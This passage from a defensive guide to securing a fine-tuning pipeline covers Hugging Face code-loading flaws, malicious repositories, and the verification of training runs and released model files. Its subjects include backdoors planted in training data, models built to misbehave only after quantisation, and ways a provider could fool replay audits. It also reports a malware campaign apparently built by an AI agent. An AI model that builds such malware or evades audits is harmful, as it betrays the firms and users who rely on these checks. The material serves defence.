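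Datasets can also carry code. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset that abused a remote-code loader, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026).

### Flaws in the safeguard

Leaving `trust_remote_code` off should stop a model's Python files from running, but in 2026 researchers found several ways around this setting. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. When loading a model, the library first downloaded the configuration and checked whether the model required custom code, then found and imported the code in a later stage. Any code that the check missed but the later stage found would run without permission.

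One flaw arose when the user named no custom code. The later stage still inserted the empty value, which Python writes as "None", into a file name and looked for `None.py`. The check didn't look for that file, so an attacker only had to add it to the repository. The rest of the model could work normally.

Another flaw arose because the library fetched the configuration and the remaining files in separate requests, each of which took the newest version at that moment. An attacker who changed the repository between the requests could get code past the check. The gap was about 0.3 seconds, too short to catch a chosen victim. But if 10,000 first-time downloads were spread evenly over a day, an average of 0.035 downloads would be in the gap at any moment, so an attacker who repeatedly made and reversed the change would hit one victim in about 29 attempts.

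Another researcher reported three more variants, two of which involve models loaded from a local folder. These two particularly affect careful firms that download a model once, review it and then load only the local copy. The check was part of the download stage, which the library skipped for local copies. Version 0.38.0, released on 30 April 2026, moved the check to the point where the code loads.

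The support assistant is a text model and wouldn't use diffusers, but transformers also had security flaws. Zaban and Shani found a timing flaw that let an attacker swap the code after the user had agreed to run it. The library printed a warning but still ran the new code. A separate flaw, described in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), didn't require the user's agreement. An attacker could put the name of a repository into one internal field of a model's `config.json` file, and loading the model in the normal way would download and run Python from that repository. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* adds that the attack worked only if an optional package called kernels was installed, which is common on machines that run models on graphics processors. Version 5.3.0 of transformers fixed this flaw.

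Pinning the model to an exact commit (one saved version of a repository) closes the timing gap in diffusers because both requests then fetch the same files. Pinning does not protect against a `None.py` that was already in that version. Whatever the setting is, a reviewer should search the downloaded folder for every Python file and every reference to another repository. The reviewer should also load the model for the first time on an isolated machine that holds no credentials.

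### Repositories made to steal credentials

A fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which appeared on Hugging Face in May 2026, delivered malware without relying on a software flaw. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attackers copied the real description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. The script first ran decoy code that produced fake training output. A function supposedly meant to verify checksums then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it. On Windows, the command installed a program that stole browser passwords, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. On other systems, it failed without a message.

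The repository reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns typical of automatic generation. Popularity is therefore poor evidence that a repository is safe.

The `trust_remote_code` setting didn't protect the victims either, because they started the script themselves. Checking file hashes wouldn't have helped much more, because the attackers could change the command on the text-sharing site at any time without changing any file in the repository. A reviewer who approves code that downloads and runs something from another server is also approving whatever that server sends later.

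Attackers used the model-loading process instead in a November 2026 campaign. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings of the security company JFrog. On 24 November a new account published a model called "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", which contained malicious code and no real weights. Its configuration directed the library to the attacker's Python files, so loading the model with remote code allowed would run them before the library read any weights. The code collected passwords and access keys from the machine's environment and uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face.

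The malware first stole data from the attacker's own machine, when a test run fourteen seconds after the upload published the attacker's access key and database password. From this material, JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built and tested the malware, though it couldn't identify the person directing the agent. Five hours after the upload, the same account published another model, which had no weight files, and Hugging Face showed no warning for this one. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no real victims.

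A common precaution is to block a training machine from every website except the ones it needs. In this case, the allowed sites would probably have included Hugging Face, where the stolen keys went. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such machines download from Hugging Face but blocking uploads to it.

A repository can also become malicious after someone has reviewed it. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned 3,273,389 public model repositories and found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. In the main campaign, the attacker published model files with malware hidden at the end, then later changed the chat template so that the model would print the command that unpacks the malware. Five is very few, but the count includes only what one researcher's scan could recognise. The firm should review the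 template along with the code, pin the version it reviewed, and repeat the review before using a newer version.

### What automatic scanners find

Siddiq and colleagues ran four scanners on the code that could run on loading. For the 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, they report:

| Scanner | Repositories flagged | Most common finding | Share of that scanner's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 7.70% | Use of Python's `assert` statement | 78% |
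| YARA | 6.98% | Signature of a 3D graphics file format | 83% |
| CodeQL | 5.16% | Possible timing attack on a secret | 98% |
| Semgrep | 4.60% | NumPy functions inside PyTorch code | 42% |

These are mostly signs of careless programming. An `assert` statement is a routine check that a condition holds, and a file that matches a graphics format isn't an attack. More worrying findings, such as code that executes text as a program, were much rarer. The percentages therefore don't show how many repositories are malicious. A reviewer who gets a long report should sort the findings by type before reading them.

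Siddiq and colleagues also tried four tools of the kind that Hugging Face uses on uploaded files, including ClamAV and PickleScan. The tools flagged nothing in the code that could run when a model loads. However, they mainly examine saved model files, whose unsafe formats are a separate problem, so a clean result is little evidence that the Python code beside the weights is safe.

None of these scanners would detect a flipped reward sign or a swapped loss mask, because both are valid code with the wrong meaning. Finding such faults requires a person or an AI model to compare the code with the purpose of the run. The firm can measure how well its reviewers do this by planting known faults in copies of the script. If they find 14 of 20, their detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. The firm should also give them some clean copies to measure how often they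 raise false alarms. The result applies only to faults like the planted ones, and a patient insider would try to write subtler ones.

### Linking the review to the run

As with the dataset, approving the code doesn't show that the run used it. If an engineer gets an out-of-memory error after the review and edits the batch size on the training machine, the log might still record the approved commit, because a commit identifier doesn't cover uncommitted edits.

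The review should end with a signed list of what the reviewers approved: the commit of the training code, the digest of the container, the hashes of the packages, the commit of the base model and its loading code, and the complete settings. The training machine should block the run if the code has uncommitted edits or any value differs from the list. The run's own record must contain the same values, written by the training system at the start, because values an engineer enters afterwards show only what he believes he ran.

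## Recording the training run and checking the record

An auditor needs a log of the training run because a signed list of approved code, packages and settings doesn't show what the training machine did with them. The auditor also needs a way to check whether the log is true, since the people who ran the training may control it.

### What a useful log contains

With the tutorial's settings, the firm's run leaves 187 loss readings, which could look normal even if the script had loaded last year's export. A log that can answer an auditor's questions holds much more:

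| Entry | What the log holds | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the job | Account, machine, time | A run that nobody approved |
| Code and software | Commit, uncommitted edits, container digest | A script that someone changed after the review |
| Data and base model | Merkle root of the dataset, hashes of the base model's files | Last year's export |
| Settings | Every value the program used, including defaults | A learning rate left over from full fine-tuning |
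| Randomness | Seeds and the state of each random number generator | Why a repeat of the run gives a different result |
| Batch order | The row numbers in every batch | Rows that the model saw 100 times or never |
| Each step | Loss, learning rate, size of the weight update | A step that changed nothing, or far too much |
| Each checkpoint | Its hash and the hash of its parent | A checkpoint from another run |
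| Restarts | Time, reason, hash of the checkpoint loaded | A checkpoint that someone swapped during a pause |
| Storage access | Every read, write and deletion, with the account | A dataset overwritten with stolen credentials |

The size of the update at step i is the length of the change in the trainable weights, ‖θᵢ − θᵢ₋₁‖. Each step's entry takes a few hundred bytes, so a record of all 1,875 steps fits in about a megabyte, and there is little reason to log only every tenth step.

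A seed alone isn't enough to reproduce the random choices in a run. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU) and an Apple GPU produce three different random sequences from the same seed. With ordinary data loaders, the batch order also changes with the number of GPUs. The log should therefore record the actual row numbers and describe the hardware.

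The log should have a separate entry for each restart, because a modified checkpoint can enter the run at that point. If a run crashes at step 1,340 and resumes from the checkpoint saved at step 1,300, the log should show steps 1,301 to 1,340 twice. The hash of the loaded checkpoint should also match the hash recorded when it was saved. If the hashes differ, the file changed between saving and loading.

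The storage system and the operating system have to write some entries in the training record, because the training script can't record what other programs do. A loss curve would not show an attack like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. To trace such an attack, investigators need infrastructure logs of the programs that started, the network connections they opened and the credentials they used.

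### Making the log hard to rewrite

An engineer who trained on the wrong file may be tempted to correct the log afterwards. A thief with the team's credentials has an even stronger reason to do so. The usual defence is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

cᵢ = H(entryᵢ ∥ cᵢ₋₁)

If someone changes the entry for step 700, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 701. To hide the edit, they have to recompute all 1,175 later hashes.

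A computer can do that in well under a second. The chain therefore protects the log only if someone outside the training team has a copy of a later hash. The firm could send the newest hash to a system that the security team runs, say every 100 steps. Anyone who then rewrites step 700 would also have to change the copies from step 700 onwards. The copies should include the step number, because deleting the last 300 entries leaves a shorter chain that is still valid.

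The log belongs in append-only storage, which allows new entries but prevents changes to old ones or their deletion. Administrators can often turn this protection off, so nobody on the training team should have an administrator account for that storage. This separation also helps an honest team show later that it didn't alter the record.

After the last step, the team seals the log by sending the final hash to the outside party. The log should also cover failed and abandoned runs. Otherwise, a team could train twice, seal the record of the clean run and release the model from the other run.

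### Why a sealed log can still be false

Sealing prevents later edits, but the entries may have been false when the program wrote them. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, describe two ways an outside training provider might cheat. A client who pays for three epochs over 100,000 examples may get a model trained for one epoch over 50,000, which is good enough to pass rough checks. Or a malicious employee may add backdoor examples to the training set and remove them after the run. In both cases, the provider could write a log with the right dataset hash and a plausible loss curve, and seal it properly.

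To test such a log by replay, an auditor loads a saved state, reruns some of the recorded steps, and compares the result with the record. If a provider invented the loss at step 700, the auditor could detect this by recomputing it.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, describe a complete procedure of this kind for LoRA fine-tuning:

1. Before training, the client and the provider commit to the base model, the settings, the dataset's Merkle root and the rules for choosing which steps to check. During the run, the provider writes a chained record for each step, with hashes of the batch and of the training state before and after it. It also saves a full checkpoint every few steps.
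2. After the last step, the provider seals the run by handing over the end of the chain, a Merkle root over all the records and the hash of the final weights.
3. Only then does a random number determine which steps the auditor will check.
4. For each chosen step, the provider hands over the nearest earlier checkpoint and the batches since then. The auditor checks their hashes and restores the checkpoint.
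5. The auditor recomputes every step from the checkpoint to the chosen one and compares the state, the loss and the update size with the sealed record. A difference of a single bit leads to rejection, and so does a missing file.

The random number that selects which steps to check has to come after the seal. If the provider knew in advance that the auditor would check steps 40 and 900, it could run those steps honestly and cheat on the rest. The full design takes the number from drand, a public source of randomness, so that neither side can choose it.

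The checkpoint must hold the weights, the optimiser state, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generators and the position in the dataset. If any of these is missing, a run can fail the comparison even if the developer reported it honestly.

### The chance of catching an altered step

If an auditor randomly samples s of N steps and k of the N are altered, the chance of choosing at least one altered step is P = 1 − C(N−k, s) / C(N, s), the same formula as for finding a bad row in a random sample. For N = 200 and s = 10, Xia and colleagues get 5.00% for one altered step, 22.83% for five and 40.85% for ten. In the firm's run of 1,875 steps, a sample of 50 would include at least one of five altered steps about 13% of the time. A 90% chance would require sampling about 690 steps.

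Sampling random steps is much better at catching a provider who cut the run short to save money than at catching a backdoor. If half the steps never took place, a sample of ten would miss every missing step in only about one in 1,000 audits. A backdoor may need only a few altered steps. Fifty poisoned rows fit into two batches of 32, and a sample of 50 steps would include at least one of those two steps only about 5% of the time.

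Checking later steps doesn't reveal tampering at an earlier one. If someone tampers with step 700, the weights stay wrong for the rest of the run, but the provider may compute the steps after it correctly from those wrong weights. Replaying step 900 from a checkpoint at step 895 would then show no error.

Replay has to start from a checkpoint, so it also covers some steps that the auditor didn't choose. In a calculation for 200-step runs with five skipped updates, a uniform sample of ten steps had a 22.83% chance of including at least one skipped update, but replaying to those ten steps had a 55% chance of covering one. An attacker who knows the checkpoint schedule can reduce this advantage by tampering just before each checkpoint, because fewer replays reach those steps.

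The spacing of the checkpoints also determines how much the auditor must replay and how much the firm must store. The firm saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, so the auditor would have to replay about 50 steps on average to check one step. Checking 50 steps separately would take around 2,500 replayed steps, more than the whole run. With a checkpoint every five steps, the average would fall to three, and the audit would take about 150 replayed steps. The firm would then have to store 375 checkpoints. At 4 bytes per number, the adapter and its optimiser averages take about 0.5 GB per checkpoint, or roughly 190 GB in total.

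### What happened in the ReplayAudit experiments

Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 steps and planted three faults: a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. After the record was sealed, a random draw selected ten steps to replay. The first seven passed. At step 35, the record showed an update size of zero but the replay produced about 0.085, so the auditor's program rejected the run and stopped.

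The random draw had not included step 19, and the program stopped before it reached step 51. Separate checks of those two steps rejected both. The experiment shows that the procedure works from start to finish on a model of realistic size, but one random draw is weak evidence of how often it would succeed. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training.

ReplayAudit can also use the log to decide where to look. It gives each step a suspicion score,

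aᵢ = |dᵢ − median(d)| / b(d) + |uᵢ − median(u)| / b(u)

where dᵢ is the change in loss since the previous step, uᵢ is the size of the update, and b measures how much each quantity normally varies. About 80% of the sample comes from the 15% of steps with the highest scores. The rest comes at random from all the remaining steps.

To measure the savings, Xia and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 100 steps, once honestly and three times with faults. They worked out how many samples each method needed for a 90% chance of choosing a faulty step, then timed audits of that size:

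| Fault | Faulty steps among the most suspicious 15% | Samples, uniform | Samples, guided | Median audit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate four times too high in 5 steps | 2 of 5 | 37 | 12 | 49% shorter |
| Learning rate four times too high in 10 steps | 5 of 10 | 20 | 6 | 67% shorter |
| Update skipped in 5 steps | 0 of 5 | 37 | 46 | 38% longer |

The savings depend on information a real auditor doesn't have, because Xia and colleagues set the sample sizes using the known positions of the faults. They also timed all the audits on the same honest run, so the figures don't show how much audit times vary between runs.

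A provider can also defeat the scores by reporting smooth values. In one calculation for a 200-step run, replacing the revealing values with smooth ones raised the number of guided samples needed to 92, compared with 74 for uniform sampling. A replay would expose the false values only if the auditor chose those steps. Uniform sampling is therefore safer for an auditor who doesn't know what kind of fault to expect.

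The firm's run is short enough that it may not need to sample steps. In these experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model took 3.8 seconds per step with batches of 32, so the firm could repeat all 1,875 steps from the start in about two hours, checking each step once. ReplayAudit's own full check replayed 395 steps for a run of 100 because it handled each chosen step separately.

### Why an honest repeat can give different weights

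Checking a training run by replaying it is difficult because two honest runs usually produce different weights. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and the same happens when it adds the second 0.4. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums across thousands of parallel units, and different hardware combines the parts in a different order.

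Training can amplify such differences, because each step starts from the weights that the previous one produced. The simplest remedy is to use settings that force the same order every time on the same type of machine. With these settings, Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps bit for bit: 900 on a 7-billion-parameter model, 900 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 300 on a 14-billion-parameter model. Next-token prediction accuracy hardly changed in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter runs.

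Forcing the order slows training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the total slowdown was 13.4% with sequences of 512 tokens, 25.9% with 1,024 and 49.9% with 2,048. Recording the hashes and checkpoints accounted for less than one percentage point of this. The auditor also needs the same type of accelerator and the same software as the original run. A driver update between the run and the audit could make an honestly recorded run fail, so if there is a mismatch, the auditor should first check their own setup.

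Replaying the training of OPEN-1B exactly does not require matching hardware. The company Gensyn trained this 1.61-billion-parameter language model from scratch, so it shows the overhead of exact replay in pretraining rather than in fine-tuning. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every sum, the rounding of very small numbers and the method for drawing random numbers. The batch order depends only on the seed and the list of data files, not on the number of GPUs. An auditor can replay a training step on an ordinary processor, a consumer NVIDIA card or an Apple computer and get exactly the same bits.

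The run had 80,957 steps, far too many for one person to replay at home. Gensyn published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step, so that many volunteers could each check a few steps. Training cost about five times as much as with ordinary optimised software. Gensyn describes its library of exact operations as proprietary, which limits how independently outsiders can check the arithmetic.

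### Other ways to check a run

In 2021, Proof-of-Learning introduced replay as a way to check a training record. The model's owner saves checkpoints during training, and a verifier recomputes some of the stretches between them, starting with those where the weights changed most. The verifier accepts small numerical differences from the saved weights, so training needs no special settings. Proof-of-Learning argued from experiments that forging the checkpoints would take as much computation as training the model honestly.

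Later work found forgeries that took little compute to make, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024). In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) conclude that nobody can build a provably robust version of proof-of-learning without a better understanding of how training works. The tolerance is one weakness, and ReplayAudit requires identical bits because a cheat can otherwise add up many small changes that each stay within the tolerance.

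Proof-of-Learning and ReplayAudit require the auditor to see the model's weights and some of the training data. A company that sells fine-tuning of a secret model won't agree to that. Jin and colleagues built AFTUNE for this case. It checks the computation inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't tamper with if the hardware works as intended. The processor signs a statement identifying the program running there, and the client receives only the verdict.

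The protected memory, at most 16 GB on the test machine, is too small for a whole language model. AFTUNE therefore divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps. The provider trains on normal GPUs, saves the values that pass between the blocks, and sends their hashes to the client. After training, the client chooses some blocks, and the protected program recomputes them.

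The choice of which blocks to check matters more than their number. Jin and colleagues calculated the chance of catching a provider who had replaced 10% of the client's 2,048 training examples. Checking a random 20% of all blocks would catch the replacement 35.9% of the time, while checking just 10% of the blocks where data enter the model would catch it 97.8% of the time.

AFTUNE also allows small numerical differences. In the tests on training, an attack had to change the weights by orders of magnitude more than normal rounding errors do. Each of those attacks made a single change to the weights, so the tests don't rule out an attack that makes many small changes over a long run. AFTUNE also needs a lot of storage. With LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter model, it saved about 115 GB for 2,048 examples. At that rate, the firm's three epochs, a total of 60,000 examples, would need about 3.4 TB.

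A provider can use zero-knowledge proofs to prove every training step without special hardware. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for LoRA on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. For a batch of one example, the proof took 122 to 249 seconds to produce, and the cryptographic commitments it relies on took another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking a proof took less than four seconds. Even at the smallest model's 122 seconds per example, proving the firm's 60,000 examples one after another would take about 85 days, not counting the commitments.

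*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports much shorter times of 16.8 seconds per step for a rank-8 adapter and 31.2 seconds for rank 16. The final proof was 4.1 MB, and a laptop verified it in about 0.2 seconds. These are the preprint's own measurements on a different system, so the two sets of times aren't directly comparable.

| Method | What the auditor relies on | Reported cost | Models tested |
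|---|---|---|---|
| ReplayAudit | Matching hardware and software, access to data and weights | Training 13.4–49.9% slower at 7 billion parameters, plus the replay | 1.5 to 14 billion parameters |
| AFTUNE, with LoRA | The processor's protected area, a hash of the base model published in advance | Training 13–17% slower, 115–152 GB per 2,048 examples | 8 and 14 billion |
| Zero-knowledge proof by Liao and colleagues | Cryptographic assumptions, correct commitments to the data and model | 122–249 seconds per example, plus 156–554 seconds for commitments | 3 to 13 billion |
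| OPEN-1B | Published data and checkpoints, Gensyn's library | About five times ordinary training | 1.61 billion, from scratch |

If the firm trains the model on its own machines, the most practical choice is to repeat the run with fixed settings. If an outside provider does the training and will share the details of the run, including the weights, the firm can check a sample of the training steps, as in ReplayAudit. If the provider keeps the weights secret, the firm needs something like AFTUNE, and has to persuade the provider to install it before the run begins.

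Some proofs require less computation because they cover only one property of the training. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a proof of differentially private training can show that the program shrank each row's gradient and added the promised noise. A firm that advertises differential privacy could use such a proof to support its claim.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well the finished model scores on texts that the auditor chooses, without proving the training steps. A longer run therefore doesn't require more computation for the proof. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the operations that the paper covers took 131 seconds. But a good score doesn't show which data the model was trained on, so this proof can't replace a check of the run.

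### What can be wrong after the log passes

Xia and colleagues exclude harmful data that both sides committed to before training. A replay on the supplier's 200 poisoned rows would reproduce the backdoor. Simulations that included this case as a control had a detection rate of zero, by design.

Replaying the run also misses faults in the approved code. If the code flips the sign of the reward, the replay produces the same bad model as the original run. The replay needs matching software, so the auditor normally installs the same container as the training team. If a package in that container secretly adds a backdoor to the loss, the auditor's copy will do so too. An auditor who rebuilds the container from separately obtained packages may catch a tampered image, but not a malicious release that everyone downloads.

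An auditor who replays only a sample of steps also can't be certain about the rest. The audit report should therefore list the recomputed steps, the sample size and the chance of missing a given number of altered steps. Without these details, a reader who sees "the log passed" can't tell whether the auditor checked ten steps or all 1,875.

The seal contains the hash of the final adapter, but the auditor has to recompute the last part of the run to confirm that the recorded steps produce that file. Once the firm merges or compresses the adapter, the hash changes, so the auditor can no longer use the training log to identify the file that customers will use.

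## Verifying the checkpoint and the files released with it

At the end of training, the firm has an adapter whose hash appears in the sealed log. Before customers can use it, the firm copies it to other machines, merges it into the base model and compresses the result. Someone could swap a file or pick the wrong one at any of these steps. The firm therefore lists the name and hash of every file that affects the assistant's behaviour, signs the list, and checks the files against it after each transfer.

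### What the manifest has to cover

The trained weights are only part of what determines the assistant's answers. For the support assistant, the manifest needs at least these entries:

| Item | What the firm records | A fault this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Exact commit and the hash of every weight file | A merge into a newer version of the base |
| Adapter | Hashes of its weights and its configuration file | The checkpoint from step 1,100 in place of the last one |
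| Tokenizer | Hash of each of its files | Text cut into different tokens from those in training |
| Chat template | Hash of the template file | Instructions that somebody added to every conversation |
| Settings | System prompt, end markers, sampling settings | Tests with one system prompt and service with another |
| Loading code | Hash of every Python file, or a note that there is none | A program that runs when the model loads |

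Verifying the small files matters as much as verifying the large ones. An adapter's configuration file, for example, holds the scaling constant α. If somebody changes α from 32 to 320, the hash of the adapter's weight file stays the same, but the loaded model applies the adapter at ten times the intended strength.

Hashing is fast enough to cover every file. A computer that hashes 500 MB per second can process the 16 GiB base model in about 35 seconds. The check should fail if a file in the manifest is missing or different, or if the folder contains a file that the manifest doesn't list. Otherwise an attacker could add a file like the `None.py` that the diffusers library loaded by mistake, and every listed hash would still match.

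### Signing the manifest

Anyone who can replace the files can usually replace a list of hashes stored beside them, so the firm has to sign the list. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why the two older ways of signing software don't suit models. If the firm signs the whole release as one block, changing one configuration file means signing and distributing many gigabytes again. If it signs each file separately, someone can combine January's adapter with June's tokenizer, and both signatures will be valid even though nobody tested the two files together.

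OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) avoids both problems by hashing each file separately and putting one signature over the whole list. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, developed the format with engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain, the signature is a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. The signature file has three layers, each inside the next:

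| Layer | Contents |
|---|---|
| Statement | The path and hash of every file in the release |
| Envelope | The statement and the signature over it |
| Bundle | The envelope and what a verifier needs to check it: a public key or certificates and, for signatures made through Sigstore, the details of the log entry |

An auditor can decode the file with standard tools and read the list. In Red Hat's demonstration, an engineer signs and successfully verifies a 2-billion-parameter IBM model, then deletes its `config.json`. The next verification fails with a signature mismatch.

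The format allows for notes on training data and hardware, but that part was still future work when Maruseac and colleagues introduced the format. Until that part is ready, the firm can put its AIBOM and training attestation in the release folder as ordinary files, so that the same signature covers them.

OMS accepts several kinds of keys, including ones the firm generates and stores itself. A stored key is a risk, because malware like that in the LiteLLM packages could steal it, and the thief could then sign anything in the firm's name. Sigstore, a free public signing service, avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends it as the default for every training pipeline. The signing works as follows:

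1. The signing program proves who is running it with a login token from an identity provider such as GitHub. For an automated job, the token identifies the job.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that ties a fresh key to that identity. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model.
3. The program signs the manifest with the key.
4. It enters the signature and the certificate in Rekor, a public append-only log, and receives an inclusion proof like the one for a row in the dataset's Merkle tree.
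5. A verifier later checks the signature, the certificate and the proof. This works even after the certificate has expired, because the log shows when the signing took place.

An insider with the right login can still produce a valid signature, and Sigstore's log only makes that signature visible. Sigstore's claim that the log prevents a rogue insider from releasing new models as if the company had signed them is therefore too strong. Someone has to compare the log with the firm's list of releases. If the firm has released four models this year and the log shows five signatures under its identity, it has something to investigate. The log also shows outsiders when the firm signs. A firm that minds this can run a private copy of Sigstore, but outsiders then can't monitor the log on its behalf.

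### Checking at every transfer

OpenSSF advises users to verify a model when it arrives at a model-sharing site, when someone selects it for deployment, and when it becomes the input for another model. For the support assistant, this means checking the base model before training, the adapter before the merge, and the finished release when it reaches the serving machines. Each serving machine should check the copy it is about to load, because checking the stored copy can't reveal changes made in transit.

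Each time, the firm needs to answer these questions:

- Do the files match the hashes in the manifest? A mismatch reveals damage in transit or a replaced file.
- Is the signature over the manifest valid? If not, someone may have rewritten the manifest to fit other files.
- Did the expected party sign it? Without this question, the firm would accept a signature from anybody.

The fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter shows why the signer's identity matters. The attackers published it under the account name "Open-OSS", while the real model is under "openai". The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) lists six more repositories with a similar malicious loader, all under one other account and several named after well-known models. If the attackers had signed their files, the signatures would have been valid for the attackers' own identity. The verification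 command for Sigstore signatures therefore requires the user to specify the expected identity and login provider. The firm should take both from the publisher's official website, because an attacker also controls the description on a fake model page.

If the publisher of the base model doesn't sign it, the firm has no signer identity to check. It can still record the files' hashes at the first download to detect later changes, but this doesn't show that the first download was genuine.

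A signature also stays valid after a release becomes obsolete. If the firm withdraws a version because it leaks phone numbers, the old files still pass verification, and a serving machine could load them by mistake. The firm can prevent this by approving the hash of one manifest for deployment and rejecting all other manifests, even those with valid signatures.

### New files from merging and compressing

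Merging the adapter, converting the merged model to another format and quantising it (storing each weight with fewer bits) all create new files that the training log doesn't cover. Each step therefore needs a signed link from the old file to the new one:

link = Sign(H(input files) ∥ tool and version ∥ settings ∥ H(output files))

The merge has two inputs, the adapter and the exact 16-bit base. The quantisation settings include the target format and any sample text the tool used to calculate how to round the weights. With records of both steps, an auditor can trace the file on the serving machine back to the hash in the training log. If a record is missing, the auditor can't tell whether the file came from the approved adapter.

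A link records what the signer claims to have done. Unlike training, a merge is a short calculation without random choices, so the auditor can check the claim by repeating the merge. With the same inputs, software and hardware, the output should have the same hash. If the hashes differ, the auditor should first look for a difference in setup, as with a replayed training step.

Repeating the conversion doesn't show that its result is safe, because an attacker can train a model that misbehaves only after compression. *Mind the Gap* demonstrates this for GGUF, the format in which people usually share quantised models to run on their own computers. In tests on three language models and nine GGUF types, the rate of insecure code differed by 88.7 percentage points between the full-precision and quantised versions, the rate of inserting chosen content by 85.0, and the rate of refusing harmless requests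 by 30.1. An auditor who repeated the quantisation would get exactly the same malicious file, so the check would pass. The firm therefore has to run its behaviour tests again on the quantised file. It also has to test the merged 16-bit model, because those exact weights never ran during training.

### File formats that can run code

A model file can also run malicious code on the machine that opens it. Pickle, Python's general format for saving objects, stores a list of instructions that Python executes to rebuild the object. Some of these instructions import a function by name and call it with values from the file. Harmless files use such calls to rebuild complicated objects, but the format hardly restricts which function a file may call, so a malicious file can start a program while it loads.

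Safetensors, a file format that Hugging Face released in 2022, removes this route. A safetensors file contains a header describing each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, with no instructions to execute. The format can't protect the firm from Python files in the same repository, a malicious chat template or a backdoor in the weights.

Pickle is still common. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. Many of those repositories also offered a safetensors copy, but 21% had only pickle. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. New publishers may be moving away from the format, though the two samples are too different to measure a decline.

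The firm can insist on safetensors for its base model and adapter, but other files may still use pickle. PyTorch, the library used for most language-model training, saves objects with pickle by default, and full checkpoints often store the optimiser state this way. An auditor who replays training steps may therefore have to open pickle files supplied by the people under audit, and should do so with a restricted loader on an isolated machine.

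### How well loaders and scanners work

A restricted loader reads a pickle file but allows only functions on an approved list. PyTorch has had one since 2022 and made it the default in version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle, and 219 of them (15.4%) contained at least one model that this loader would not load. Users who need such a model are likely to turn the protection off. The developers of flair, a text-processing library, had already turned it off in their own code because flair's models use functions that aren't on PyTorch's list.

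PickleBall, Kellas and colleagues' loader, tries to avoid this by analysing each library's source code and making a separate list of the functions that library's models legitimately need. In their test, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones, and loading took about 2.6% longer. Most of the harmless models it refused came from a few libraries. According to Qin and colleagues, 36 of the 51 belonged to the YOLO family of image-recognition models.

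Scanners inspect a file without loading it. In *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025), Liu, Meng and colleagues tested four of them. They found 22 routes through which five common machine-learning libraries load pickle data, and all four scanners missed malicious files on 19 of those routes. They also found 133 functions that attackers could misuse, 89% of which got past even the best scanner. Several vendors acknowledged the reports, so some of these gaps may have closed since. However, when Qin and colleagues later tested three scanners on attacks that used such unusual routes, none of the scanners could read any of the files.

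The same tests showed how often scanners flag harmless files:

| Tool | Harmless files | Malicious files |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Flagged 25.4% of those it could read | None of the unusual routes read |
| ModelScan | Flagged 4.2% of those it could read | None of the unusual routes read |
| Fickling | Flagged 99.6% of those it could read | None of the unusual routes read |
| DITTO | Flagged 0.7% of 959 | Missed none of 92 |

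ModelScan's low rate overstates its performance, because it could read only 69.8% of the test files. Hugging Face uses PickleScan on its site. All 21 recent files that the site had labelled "unsafe" were among the harmless files in the test of the three older scanners.

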